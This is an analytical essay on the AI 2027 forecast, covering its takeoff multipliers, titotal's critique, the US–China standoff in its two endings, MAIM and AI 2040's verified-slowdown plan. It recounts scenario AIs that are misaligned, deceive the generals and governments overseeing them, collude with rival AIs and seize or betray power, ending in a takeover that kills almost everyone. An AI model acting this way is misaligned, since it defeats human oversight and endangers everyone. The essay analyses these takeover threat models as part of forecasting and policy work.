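The first calculation starts with every researcher working 30 times faster, which leaves each with a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more compute, and estimate 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (Their formula gives 26%, for a product of nearly 8, but the other inputs are too rough for this to matter much.) They multiply by 3 for having 30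 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best one. They then cut the result roughly in half because the copies lack diversity, which leaves a multiplier of 26.

The second calculation uses an earlier survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They estimated how much faster AI progress would go if each person at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20, with a typical value of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double the typical value, because the question concerned all AI progress and about half of that comes from compute. They then multiply by 2.5 for the higher quality of the researchers and get 24.

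The two results agree closely, but they aren't independent, because both use the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone on staff were as good as the company's best person, rather than its median person. The median answer was 6.25. They take the square root, 2.5, because a real company already has a mix of people, so raising everyone to the top level would give only part of that speedup.

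The 5 for superhuman coders may also be too high. When the five employees estimated the speedup one factor at a time, their answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. Breaking a speedup into factors seems to inflate it, and the 5 comes entirely from such a breakdown. If the 5 were inflated by the same proportion, the real multiplier would be about 2, and the first gap would take almost nine months instead of five. However, the breakdown leaves out any help superhuman coders would give in choosing experiments, which could raise the multiplier.

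The last two multipliers come from extrapolating the survey of friends beyond human ability. The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above a superhuman one, and 3.25 squared is roughly 10, so its multiplier is 10 times the superhuman researcher's 25, or 250. For superintelligence, the same reasoning would give another factor of almost 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce it to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives 2,000. Nobody has evidence about research taste above the human range, so both figures depend on the pattern among human researchers continuing well past the best of them.

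### Why the story has lower numbers

In the March 2027 chapter, the superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4, not 5, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call this an uncertain best guess. The difference probably arose because they kept adjusting the forecast after they had settled the story's course.

In "AI 2027", overall AI progress is only about twice as fast as normal when algorithms improve at four times the normal rate. Algorithms account for about half of progress, and compute still grows at the normal rate, so the average is (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5, rounded to roughly 2. Later in the story, an algorithmic multiplier of 10 becomes about 5 overall for the same reason.

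AI 2027 uses the algorithmic figure because its takeoff calculation leaves out compute growth. New chips arriving during the year would make takeoff somewhat faster than calculated.

### How much of the story the model produced

The story closely matches the model, but for the most part the model didn't produce it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland said that the team did much of the work on its compute forecast early and put the results straight into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning. Making takeoff twice as slow would have meant rewriting a large part of the story, so the team made few changes.

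Lifland said the takeoff work informed the spacing of the milestones, and Kokotajlo has said it helped the team choose the milestones and their multipliers. He thinks an early, crude version may also have changed the story's pace, though he isn't sure. He says the team otherwise used the takeoff and timelines models mostly as a sanity check.

The same few people held a view about takeoff, wrote a story that expressed it, and chose the inputs to a model whose medians came out close to the story's dates. That agreement therefore isn't independent evidence for either the dates or the medians. The model is still useful because readers who disagree with an input can replace it and see how much the result changes.

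### The dispute over the start date

The takeoff forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The case for that date is in a separate timelines model, which Lifland built with Nikola Jurkovic. One of the model's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

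In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. Much of it concerned the assumption that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, which had a weight of about 45% in the model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. The infinite series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so after 45 months the time horizon becomes infinite. The curve therefore produces a superhuman coder within four years, whatever the starting time horizon and whatever horizon the job requires. Titotal found little justification for choosing this curve.

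Titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of only a few months. Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied a much larger speedup from AI since 2022 than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3 to 30%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), traced this last problem largely to a bug in their code. Fixing it pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months, and they paid titotal $500. They also made corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, the changes moved the median under Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

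The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended the accelerating one. They argued that an AI better than people at everything could complete any task that people can, however long it takes them, so its time horizon would be infinite by METR's definition. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. They also argued that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. They now think 45% was too low a probability for acceleration.

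This is a good argument that the trend will speed up eventually, but it doesn't establish when or by how much. Lifland conceded on AXRP that the original 10% was a crude choice that seemed "roughly reasonable". He also described a mistake in the timelines model. When AI doubled the speed of research, the model doubled the rate of progress, even though each new improvement takes more research than the last. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its human-only times already include diminishing returns.

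Titotal's broader complaint was that people were basing life decisions on a weak model, and would do better to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that everyone has to act on some guess about when AGI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems right, but a model with so many intuitive inputs shouldn't persuade someone who has different intuitions.

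The authors have since replaced both models with *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original did. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would expect the remaining milestones to take longer too if a superhuman coder arrived after March 2027, because the delay would suggest that each advance takes more work than they had assumed. The ten-month figure therefore applies only if the superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule.

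## AI 2027: from the takeoff to a US–China standoff

The military standoff in *AI 2027* depends on China staying close behind. For most of 2027, DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about two months. That gap would hardly matter in ordinary times, but during the takeoff it frightens China's leaders and makes American officials afraid to pause.

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell a single story up to October 2027, then split it into two endings. By then OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending.

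| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier (DeepCent's in brackets) | China's position | Military event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | About 1.5 | 6 months behind | Chinese officials discuss a blockade or invasion of Taiwan |
| February 2027 | 3 | Has a copy of OpenBrain's best model | China steals the model, American cyberattacks do little damage, and both sides move forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | 25 (10) | 2 months behind | The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres, and Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan |
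| November 2027, race | 250 | 3 months behind | The US rejects a Chinese offer to pause |
| December 2027, race | 1,000 (200) | Still behind | American cyberattacks slow Chinese AI research by 40% |
| 2028, race | – | Has mildly superhuman AI early in the year | Both countries build robot factories and new weapons |
| 2029, race | – | – | The AIs arrange a false peace |
| December 2027, slowdown | – | Level | China considers war, and cyberattacks slow its research by 25% |
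| February 2028, slowdown | 200 (150) | Slightly behind | The US decides to race for victory, and cyberattacks slow China by 40% |
| July 2028, slowdown | – | Has a weaker superintelligence | The two AIs negotiate a treaty |

### How China keeps up

In August 2027, OpenBrain has only about twice as much compute as DeepCent, even though American companies together have 70% of the world's AI compute and China has 10%. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, and its competitors have the rest of the American share. China began nationalising its AI research in mid-2026. It sent most of its new chips to one heavily guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and put nearly all its compute to work for DeepCent.

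The compute shares come from Dean (2025), *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by one of the story's co-authors that models how many AI chips the world will make, who will own them and how the owners will use them. The forecast of China's share has held up well so far. The story gave China 12% for mid-2026. A different *Compute Forecast*, on Europe's share, reports that the AI Futures Project now assumes 11% for 2026 and that data from the research group Epoch AI suggest 11.5%.

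The giant Chinese site looks less realistic. In the scenario, Tianwan has enough power by mid-2026 for the world's largest cluster. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the world's largest. Horinger is only one Chinese site, but its capacity is far below that of the scenario's Tianwan.

Concentrating its chips wouldn't be enough to keep China close, because its weaker models do less to speed up its research. In mid-2026 it is falling further behind on algorithms. Chinese intelligence thinks it can probably steal a finished model only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The attackers use an insider's credentials to copy the 2.5-terabyte file in 25 pieces from 25 servers,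 and they finish in less than two hours.

The theft removes most of a six-month gap. By August, DeepCent's multiplier is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, so DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's multiplier has risen to 25 by then, but this difference doesn't lengthen the lag, because DeepCent is speeding up just as OpenBrain did two months earlier, like the second car on Kokotajlo's motorway ramp. The lag lengthens only if DeepCent moves more slowly than OpenBrain did at a given level of AI. Having fewer chips should eventually cause this, and in the race ending the lag reaches three months by November.

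Smaller leaks also help China, as one remaining spy passes OpenBrain's ideas to Beijing until August 2027. Dean (2025) estimates in *Security Forecast* that OpenBrain cuts the number of employees with access to its most valuable secrets from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 200 in August 2027, while the number leaking them falls from 20 to one. Dean supports the estimate of one leaker with a poll of about ten people at a security workshop. On average, they gave a 51% chance that 200 leading researchers on an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen them to avoid this.

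The rest of the story depends heavily on the theft. If it had failed and China had stayed six months behind, China would have been where OpenBrain was in June when December 2027 came, and it would have had a multiplier of 10 while OpenBrain had a superintelligence. If China had also stolen Agent-4, the United States would have had almost no lead.

### What cyberattacks do

After the theft, the US president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to Tianwan and cut the site off from outside networks. This defence keeps China in the race, though American attacks gradually set it back.

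Dean measures sabotage by how much it reduces the other side's multiplier. In August 2027, American attacks reduce China's by 10% and Chinese attacks reduce America's by 3%. By December, in the race ending, the figures are 40% and 5%. Without sabotage, DeepCent's December multiplier would have been about 333 instead of 200, and OpenBrain's about 1,050 instead of 1,000. Sabotage therefore increases the ratio of OpenBrain's multiplier to DeepCent's from about three to five.

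The 40% estimate rests on little evidence. Dean asked the same small group how much better at hacking American AI would have to be to gain an extra month of lead within three months, a slowdown of about a third. Their answers suggested that it would need to handle hacking tasks 10 to 50 times as long as China's AI could. Dean projects a 50-fold advantage by December 2027, with OpenBrain's AI handling tasks that would take a team of five experts 200,000 hours and DeepCent's handling 4,000-hour tasks. Nobody has experienced cyberwar at that level. Dean also expects defence to gain the advantage eventually, so the damage might not keep growing.

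### Plans for strikes and pressure on Taiwan

Both governments start to seriously consider using force in August 2027. American officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI could leave a rival "blind and defenseless". They prepare to take compute from other American companies and give it to OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up. The Pentagon also draws up a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Tianwan now holds about 60% of China's AI compute, which makes the compute easier to protect from hackers but also gives the Pentagon an obvious target.

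In Beijing, doves suggest another attempt to steal OpenBrain's model, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. Hawks want to act against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also wants an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail because Washington would rather increase its lead.

In a takeoff this fast, an attack on Taiwan would probably come too late to help China much. Compute in the story roughly doubles each year, so even if new chips stopped arriving in August, the United States would have only about a fifth less compute in December than otherwise, and OpenBrain could keep running its existing chips. Destroying data centres would slow research immediately. Cutting off the chip supply would do far more damage if the takeoff lasted five years.

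### The race ending

In November 2027, Agent-4 produces Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4's goals. China's leader now believes that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States easily bring down his government, and he has seen evidence that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that America shouldn't stop while it is winning, and he agrees.

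China's AI, DeepCent-2, becomes mildly superhuman in early 2028. Like Agent-5, it is misaligned, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying weapons and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. The Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both militaries accept taking humans out of the loop because they fear falling behind.

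Each country then creates special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations and AI plans production. By the end of 2028 they are making a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues list some weapons that Agent-5 might propose. One is a fleet of perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and attack them all at once, to remove the rival's second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). Another is a swarm of small explosive drones that spies could smuggle close to data centres and military bases. By 2029 there are also insect-sized drones that poison soldiers, new missile interceptors, and new missiles that are harder to intercept.

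Neither country uses its weapons against the other. The American and Chinese AIs propose a peace in which Consensus-1, a successor they design together, replaces them both. The governments believe that Consensus-1 wants America and China to flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it. Both countries let it expand its factories, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

### The slowdown ending

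When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and trains a model that reasons in readable English, so that people can check what it is planning. This makes the model safer but less capable. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, while its replacement, Safer-1, speeds it up only 20-fold at first. OpenBrain doesn't get back to Agent-4's October level until January 2028. The safety work sets OpenBrain back about three months, which is more than its entire lead over China.

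The president makes up for some of this by giving OpenBrain more compute. In November 2027 he uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over industry, to shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, against China's 10%. This fivefold advantage matters more than it would have a year earlier because AIs now do all the research in both countries, so DeepCent can't rely on a few brilliant human researchers to compensate for having fewer chips.

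By December the two sides have AIs of similar ability, and both have security too tight for hacking to do decisive damage. The attacks still slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to test its training data repeatedly for sabotage. China can see that the US, with its extra compute, will soon be far ahead, and it considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and the talks end without an agreement or a war.

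OpenBrain gradually pulls ahead again. In February 2028 Safer-3 speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent-1, and American cyberattacks now slow China by 40%. Safer-3 gives the president three options: hold back, race for victory or make a deal. He chooses to race, hoping that China won't fight and that, if it does, the two sides can reach a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons. Both countries start building robot factories. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence with Safer-4 in April, and by May the factories are producing drones and missiles as well as industrial robots.

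In July, DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4. It admits it doesn't care about China and offers to betray China in return for resources in space. Safer-4, which is loyal to the Americans, reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only that it has negotiated a good peace treaty.

The treaty also relies on an AI called Consensus-1, but this version really enforces the agreement between the two AIs. The superintelligences design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips under international monitoring. AI 2027 argues that cheating would be dangerous, because a government that broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its infrastructure would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's forces. Hidden data centres would also matter less, because each country's own treaty-bound AIs would hunt for them.

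China's government falls in 2030. When it tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, its AI systems sabotage the effort, and a bloodless coup aided by drones leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is officially part of the United Nations but obviously under American control.

### Why neither ending is a war

The AI Futures Project expects war, a deal or effective surrender because it thinks the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage. The leader's rivals will want a deal to prevent this, and without one they may choose to fight. Both endings of AI 2027 include a deal in which at least one government unknowingly surrenders power. In the race ending, both governments surrender it to the AIs, and in the slowdown ending, the Chinese government surrenders it to the United States.

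In AI 2027, America doesn't conquer China by force for two main reasons. One is that America's lead in AI is shorter than the time it takes to build weapons. In the race ending, America reaches superintelligence in December 2027, but huge arsenals appear only in 2029. China's AI is already superhuman by early 2028, so China arms itself at the same time. AI 2027 doesn't state this reason directly, but it follows from the dates.

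The more important reason is that China's AI betrays China in both endings. In the race ending, the two AIs don't want to fight each other, and in the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 makes a deal at China's expense. AI 2027 doesn't follow what is probably the most important case for the military balance, in which both superintelligences are loyal and one country is a few months ahead. Loyal AIs wouldn't betray their own governments, but they might still agree on a treaty, since people who can reliably train an AI to follow instructions could also train it to follow a treaty. The terms would depend on what each country could do to the other in a war, which the scenario doesn't work out.

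*AI 2027* also gives little explanation for China's restraint. The danger of drastic action by China should be greatest just before America pulls away, in November 2027 in the race ending and about a month later in the slowdown ending. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that if America is going to reach superintelligence three months before China, China may have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic, such as bombing American data centres. In the scenario, China reaches this point, fails to get a deal and does nothing drastic.

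Alexander compares having the first superintelligence to having nuclear weapons when a rival has none. China's nuclear weapons weaken the comparison, because superintelligence would have to neutralise them before America had a similar advantage.

Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* objects that the story simply assumes AI would give one country a decisive advantage. It also finds the leaders far too relaxed about nuclear stability. When Agent-5 promises victory over China, the American committee is "jubilant", but the review argues that real officials would be terrified of undermining deterrence and would want each side to be able to verify the other's capabilities. This criticism is fair to the November 2027 chapter but less so to the August chapter, in which the mood in Washington is as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War and diplomats are already studying treaties. The review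 also complains that every country except America and China has only a background role. Russia, for instance, has a large nuclear arsenal, but in the story it mostly issues complaints and vague threats.

### What the supplements model and what the story adds

*AI 2027* has five research supplements, covering compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Astral Codex Ten credits them with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to the debate. They give estimates of chip supplies, the dates of AI milestones, research speeds, security and sabotage, though many of the inputs are guesses.

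But none of the supplements includes a model of the military balance, a comparison of arsenals, or an estimate of the chance that an attack on submarines or missile silos would succeed. The sabotage figures come closest, but they measure damage to AI research, and a country whose AI research has slowed by 40% can still launch its missiles. The weapons, strike plans, negotiations and political response to a lead, including the decisions that prevent war, appear only in the story.

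The military events in AI 2027 come in the part of the scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues trust least. For the period up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. By the time the scenario reaches October 2027, they are guessing at the strategies of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, as the continuation they found most plausible. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Because they chose that result in advance, the slowdown ending isn't evidence that slowing down would usually end well, though they do think it is the better choice.

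### What the tabletop exercises contributed

AI 2027 draws on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of participants. Players act out the story from April 2027 onwards. The AI Futures Project has now run more than 30 of these games, which take four hours and suit 8 to 14 players. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists.

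Most games end with someone developing superintelligence. Every game has included cyberattacks, China has invaded Taiwan in some, and a few have escalated to a third world war, so the games have produced a wider range of military outcomes than the two published endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that playing the games made them be more concrete than people usually are about these questions. This is useful because a player who wants to "stop China" has to choose a method, and the other players can respond.

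The games can't show how likely the starting position is, since every game begins with China already holding the stolen model. They also can't show whether a new weapon would work. If a player orders an attack on China's submarines, someone in the room has to decide how many survive, and the result is only as reliable as that person's judgement. Estimates of how long it takes to build a drone fleet have the same limitation.

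The results also don't give a probability of war. AI researchers and congressional staff may be poor at predicting what Chinese leaders would do, and people may take risks in a game that they would never take with real nuclear weapons. Real governments would also have bureaucracies, allies and more than four hours to think. The games that ended in world war show that informed people can find a path to one from the position in April 2027, but they are weak evidence of how often real leaders would follow it.

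## Fast takeoff with deterrence or a treaty: Superintelligence Strategy and AI 2040

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders watch the United States pull away, fail to get a deal and do nothing drastic. Two other texts accept that takeoff could be fast, but in them governments act before one country dominates. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect the country that is behind to sabotage the leader's AI project. In *AI 2040* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends that the two countries agree to slow down. Sabotage and an agreement are both harder if takeoff is short, because spies need time to find a dangerous project and inspectors need time to check one.

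### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Like Aschenbrenner, all three think the first country with superintelligence could dominate the others. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States should win the race, but they conclude that its rivals would stop it first. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and forcibly stop each other, with cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

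They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Their escalation ladder runs roughly as follows:

1. Spies find out what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished model disappoints.
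3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre needs.
4. Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that physical strikes would be necessary. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes an attack on a data centre for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent, which would let a country show that it isn't making a bid for superintelligence.

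The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a country whose superintelligence project is sabotaged loses mainly the project, while a country that launches a nuclear attack can expect to lose its cities. After sabotage, a country can repair the data centre and try again. MAIM therefore deters by making success unlikely, and a government that thinks it has a decent chance of succeeding may still go ahead.

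### How fast the rival has to be

The threat works only if a rival can act before the leader's AI makes the attack useless. We can write the condition as

time to detect + time to decide + time to attack < time from the red line to the point of no return

where the red line is whatever development a rival has said it won't tolerate. Suppose China needs two months to confirm that OpenBrain has crossed it, two months to decide and one month to attack. These delays are invented, but the central estimates in *AI 2027* supply the other side of the inequality. Takeoff lasts about ten months from the superhuman coder and about five and a half from the superhuman AI researcher. If the red line is the first milestone, China has five months to spare. If it is the second, China has two weeks. In the fastest tenth of that forecast's simulated runs, the whole takeoff is over within about three months,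 so the attack comes too late wherever the red line is. A takeoff of six years would leave time for warnings, negotiations and a second attempt.

The point of no return could also come well before superintelligence. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, by December 2027 both countries' AIs have made their data centres too secure for hacking to do decisive damage. From then on, a rival would have to skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder and consider bombing the data centres.

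Partial sabotage could still help China. If it slowed OpenBrain's research by 40%, as much as American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's in the race ending, the last five and a half months of takeoff would take about nine months. That delay would nearly erase a four-month American lead. But the United States would presumably retaliate, which would slow both projects and leave their order much the same.

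A slow takeoff has its own danger. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Kreps argues that a long and ambiguous period before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation. This is a fair warning, since each extra year gives someone another chance to mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Still, a slow takeoff would give governments years to check doubtful reports, and a fast one that left them only weeks probably wouldn't give them enough time.

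### Can a rival see the red line?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold centred his 2025 critique of MAIM on how hard AI progress is to observe. Governments can count chips and measure power use, but these are poor guides to what an AI can do, as DeepSeek's cheap reasoning model illustrates. A rival that relies on them could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. A data centre can also serve customers one week and run automated researchers the next, and satellite images wouldn't show the change.

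Red lines are difficult for a related reason. Full automation of AI research is the obvious one, but automation happens gradually. If China had promised to act once AI did half of Anthropic's research with little supervision, it would have needed access to the company's internal figures and a reason to trust them. A compute threshold would be easier to check, but better algorithms keep lowering the amount of compute that is dangerous.

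The argument for MAIM assumes that, after an attack, the United States would accept the loss of a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars and stop, instead of striking back. If each government expects the other to give way, the attacks escalate into the war that MAIM was meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja published a reply to their critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence can work with imperfect intelligence and somewhat blurred red lines, that governments can clarify those lines by talking to each other, and that the alternatives are worse. Their argument is persuasive if takeoff lasts several years but much less so if it lasts several months, because the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades learning to read each other's nuclear signals and made some frightening mistakes in the process.

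### AI 2040: the same takeoff, three years later

*AI 2040* rejects sabotage as a strategy and recommends Plan A, a US–China deal that both sides can verify. The AI Futures Project presents the effects of adopting the plan as predictions, but not the adoption itself. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains that the team had America make only good choices and everyone else behave as they naturally would, including by trying to cheat.

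If governments don't intervene, superintelligence arrives in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives a more detailed timetable that ends in early 2031. It is strikingly similar to the one in *AI 2027*:

| Milestone | *AI 2027*: date in the story | Multiplier | *AI 2040* without a deal | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding automated | March 2027 | 5 | Early 2030 | 5 |
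| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | Mid-2030 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | Late 2030 | 2,000 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | Early 2031 | 10,000 |

In both scenarios, takeoff lasts about a year if nobody slows it down. They differ in when it starts and, above all, in what governments do. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American president refuses China's offer of a pause, whereas in *AI 2040* an American president proposes one and China accepts. Larsen, the lead author, described the aim in Axios' *First look* (2026) as spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

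The AI Futures Project also doesn't expect the winner of a race to have "much of a lead". But it worries that even a few months' lead would let a tiny group, or one person, control the world's only superintelligences and use them to take over.

### What the two countries agree to

The deal begins in 2029. As Hamamoto summarises it, companies that own large numbers of AI chips declare them, suppliers publish their sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops, but existing models keep running in data centres fitted with devices that would reveal any new training. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute, and most other countries have joined.

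Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. The countries slow down whenever safety requires it, publish almost all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and keep progress reversible. They raise AI capability gradually until 2035, when it matches top human experts in every field, and then pause to work on alignment. The final move towards superintelligence starts in 2040.

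The plan holds back better algorithms but allows enormous growth in compute, because a government can switch off or blow up a data centre, whereas nobody can take back a leaked algorithm. The plan's version of deterrence, "mutually assured compute destruction", also relies on being able to destroy data centres. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. America would likewise destroy its chips in Mongolia. The country that breaks the deal therefore loses much of the compute it would need to exploit the breach.

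This resembles MAIM without the uncertainty. Superintelligence Strategy assumes that a rival can find and disable the right data centre, whereas under Plan A the data centre is near the rival, which knows what is inside. This would work badly if one side could secretly move its chips home or protect them from attack, so it depends on inspections continuing until the deal fails.

The deal also has to cover factories. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start, and America could easily defeat China even without a lead in AI. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor. Hamamoto reports that the plan allocates 35% of compute and robots to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to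 everyone else.

The plan in *AI 2040* is meant to stop the US or China from dominating the other, but it leaves open a major question about weapons. In *Plan A*, a list of research suggestions published a day after the scenario, the AI Futures Project says it still has to work out whether the two countries should agree to limit AI-designed superweapons. Under such an agreement, one country could gain an advantage by developing these weapons in secret, but without one, the two might have an arms race that destroys the planet.

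### What the takeoff figures imply if the deal fails

One supplement to *AI 2040*, by Lifland, compares Plan A with other courses the United States could take from 2029. He measures takeoff from automated coding to AI that could seize power from humans, which needn't be full superintelligence. Hamamoto gives his median estimates, along with the range of probabilities that five of the team assign to each plan actually happening:

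| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation, no sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
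| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he isn't confident in the exact numbers, but he trusts the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Plan B is the closest to MAIM, although it uses sabotage to widen an American lead rather than prevent one. The team thinks Plan B carries a high risk of war.

The slowdown depends on how much research slows when it has less compute. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes takeoff six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Alexander puts the share of chips that inspectors might never find at 1.5%. If the team's rule holds that far, a takeoff that would take one year with all the chips would take a hidden project about 26 years with 1.5% of them, or 10 to 44 years across the interval. This is a long extrapolation and ignores any help from published research, but it fits the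 team's own result, which Astral Codex Ten reports as "somewhere north of a decade" before a hidden project could give its owner a decisive advantage.

An open collapse of the deal is more dangerous than hidden cheating. The figures in Hamamoto imply that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents of AI compute when the deal begins, an H100 being a standard Nvidia AI chip. By 2034 it has 60 billion, over 200 times as many. Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder", since companies could quickly redirect it to AI research if the rules broke down. By the same rule, even ten times as much compute would shorten a one-year takeoff to about two months. The rule probably fails well before 200 times, because a large training run alone takes months, but the extra compute would still speed up the takeoff. If the mutual destruction of compute didn't work, the takeoff after a failed deal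 could be much faster than the one the deal prevented, and it would start from AIs close to the level of top experts.

Published research would give both countries the same algorithms, so neither would start with much of a lead. But the United States would have 1.75 times as much compute as China, which by the same rule would make its research about 1.5 times as fast. If the US takeoff took a year, China would finish about six months later. If it took two months, China would finish about one month later. From an equal start, a very fast takeoff therefore produces a shorter lead, though capabilities advance more in each month of it.

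The team replied to Davidson that another version of the plan could limit compute instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a supporter of this version thought that in many cases it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. However, limiting compute also slows useful AI.

Alexander's precedents aren't encouraging about how long the deal would last. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project admits that it needs to study more carefully how long such agreements usually last. It prefers a slowdown to a complete halt mainly because it fears the agreement might collapse, and a slowdown would let alignment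 research continue while the agreement held.

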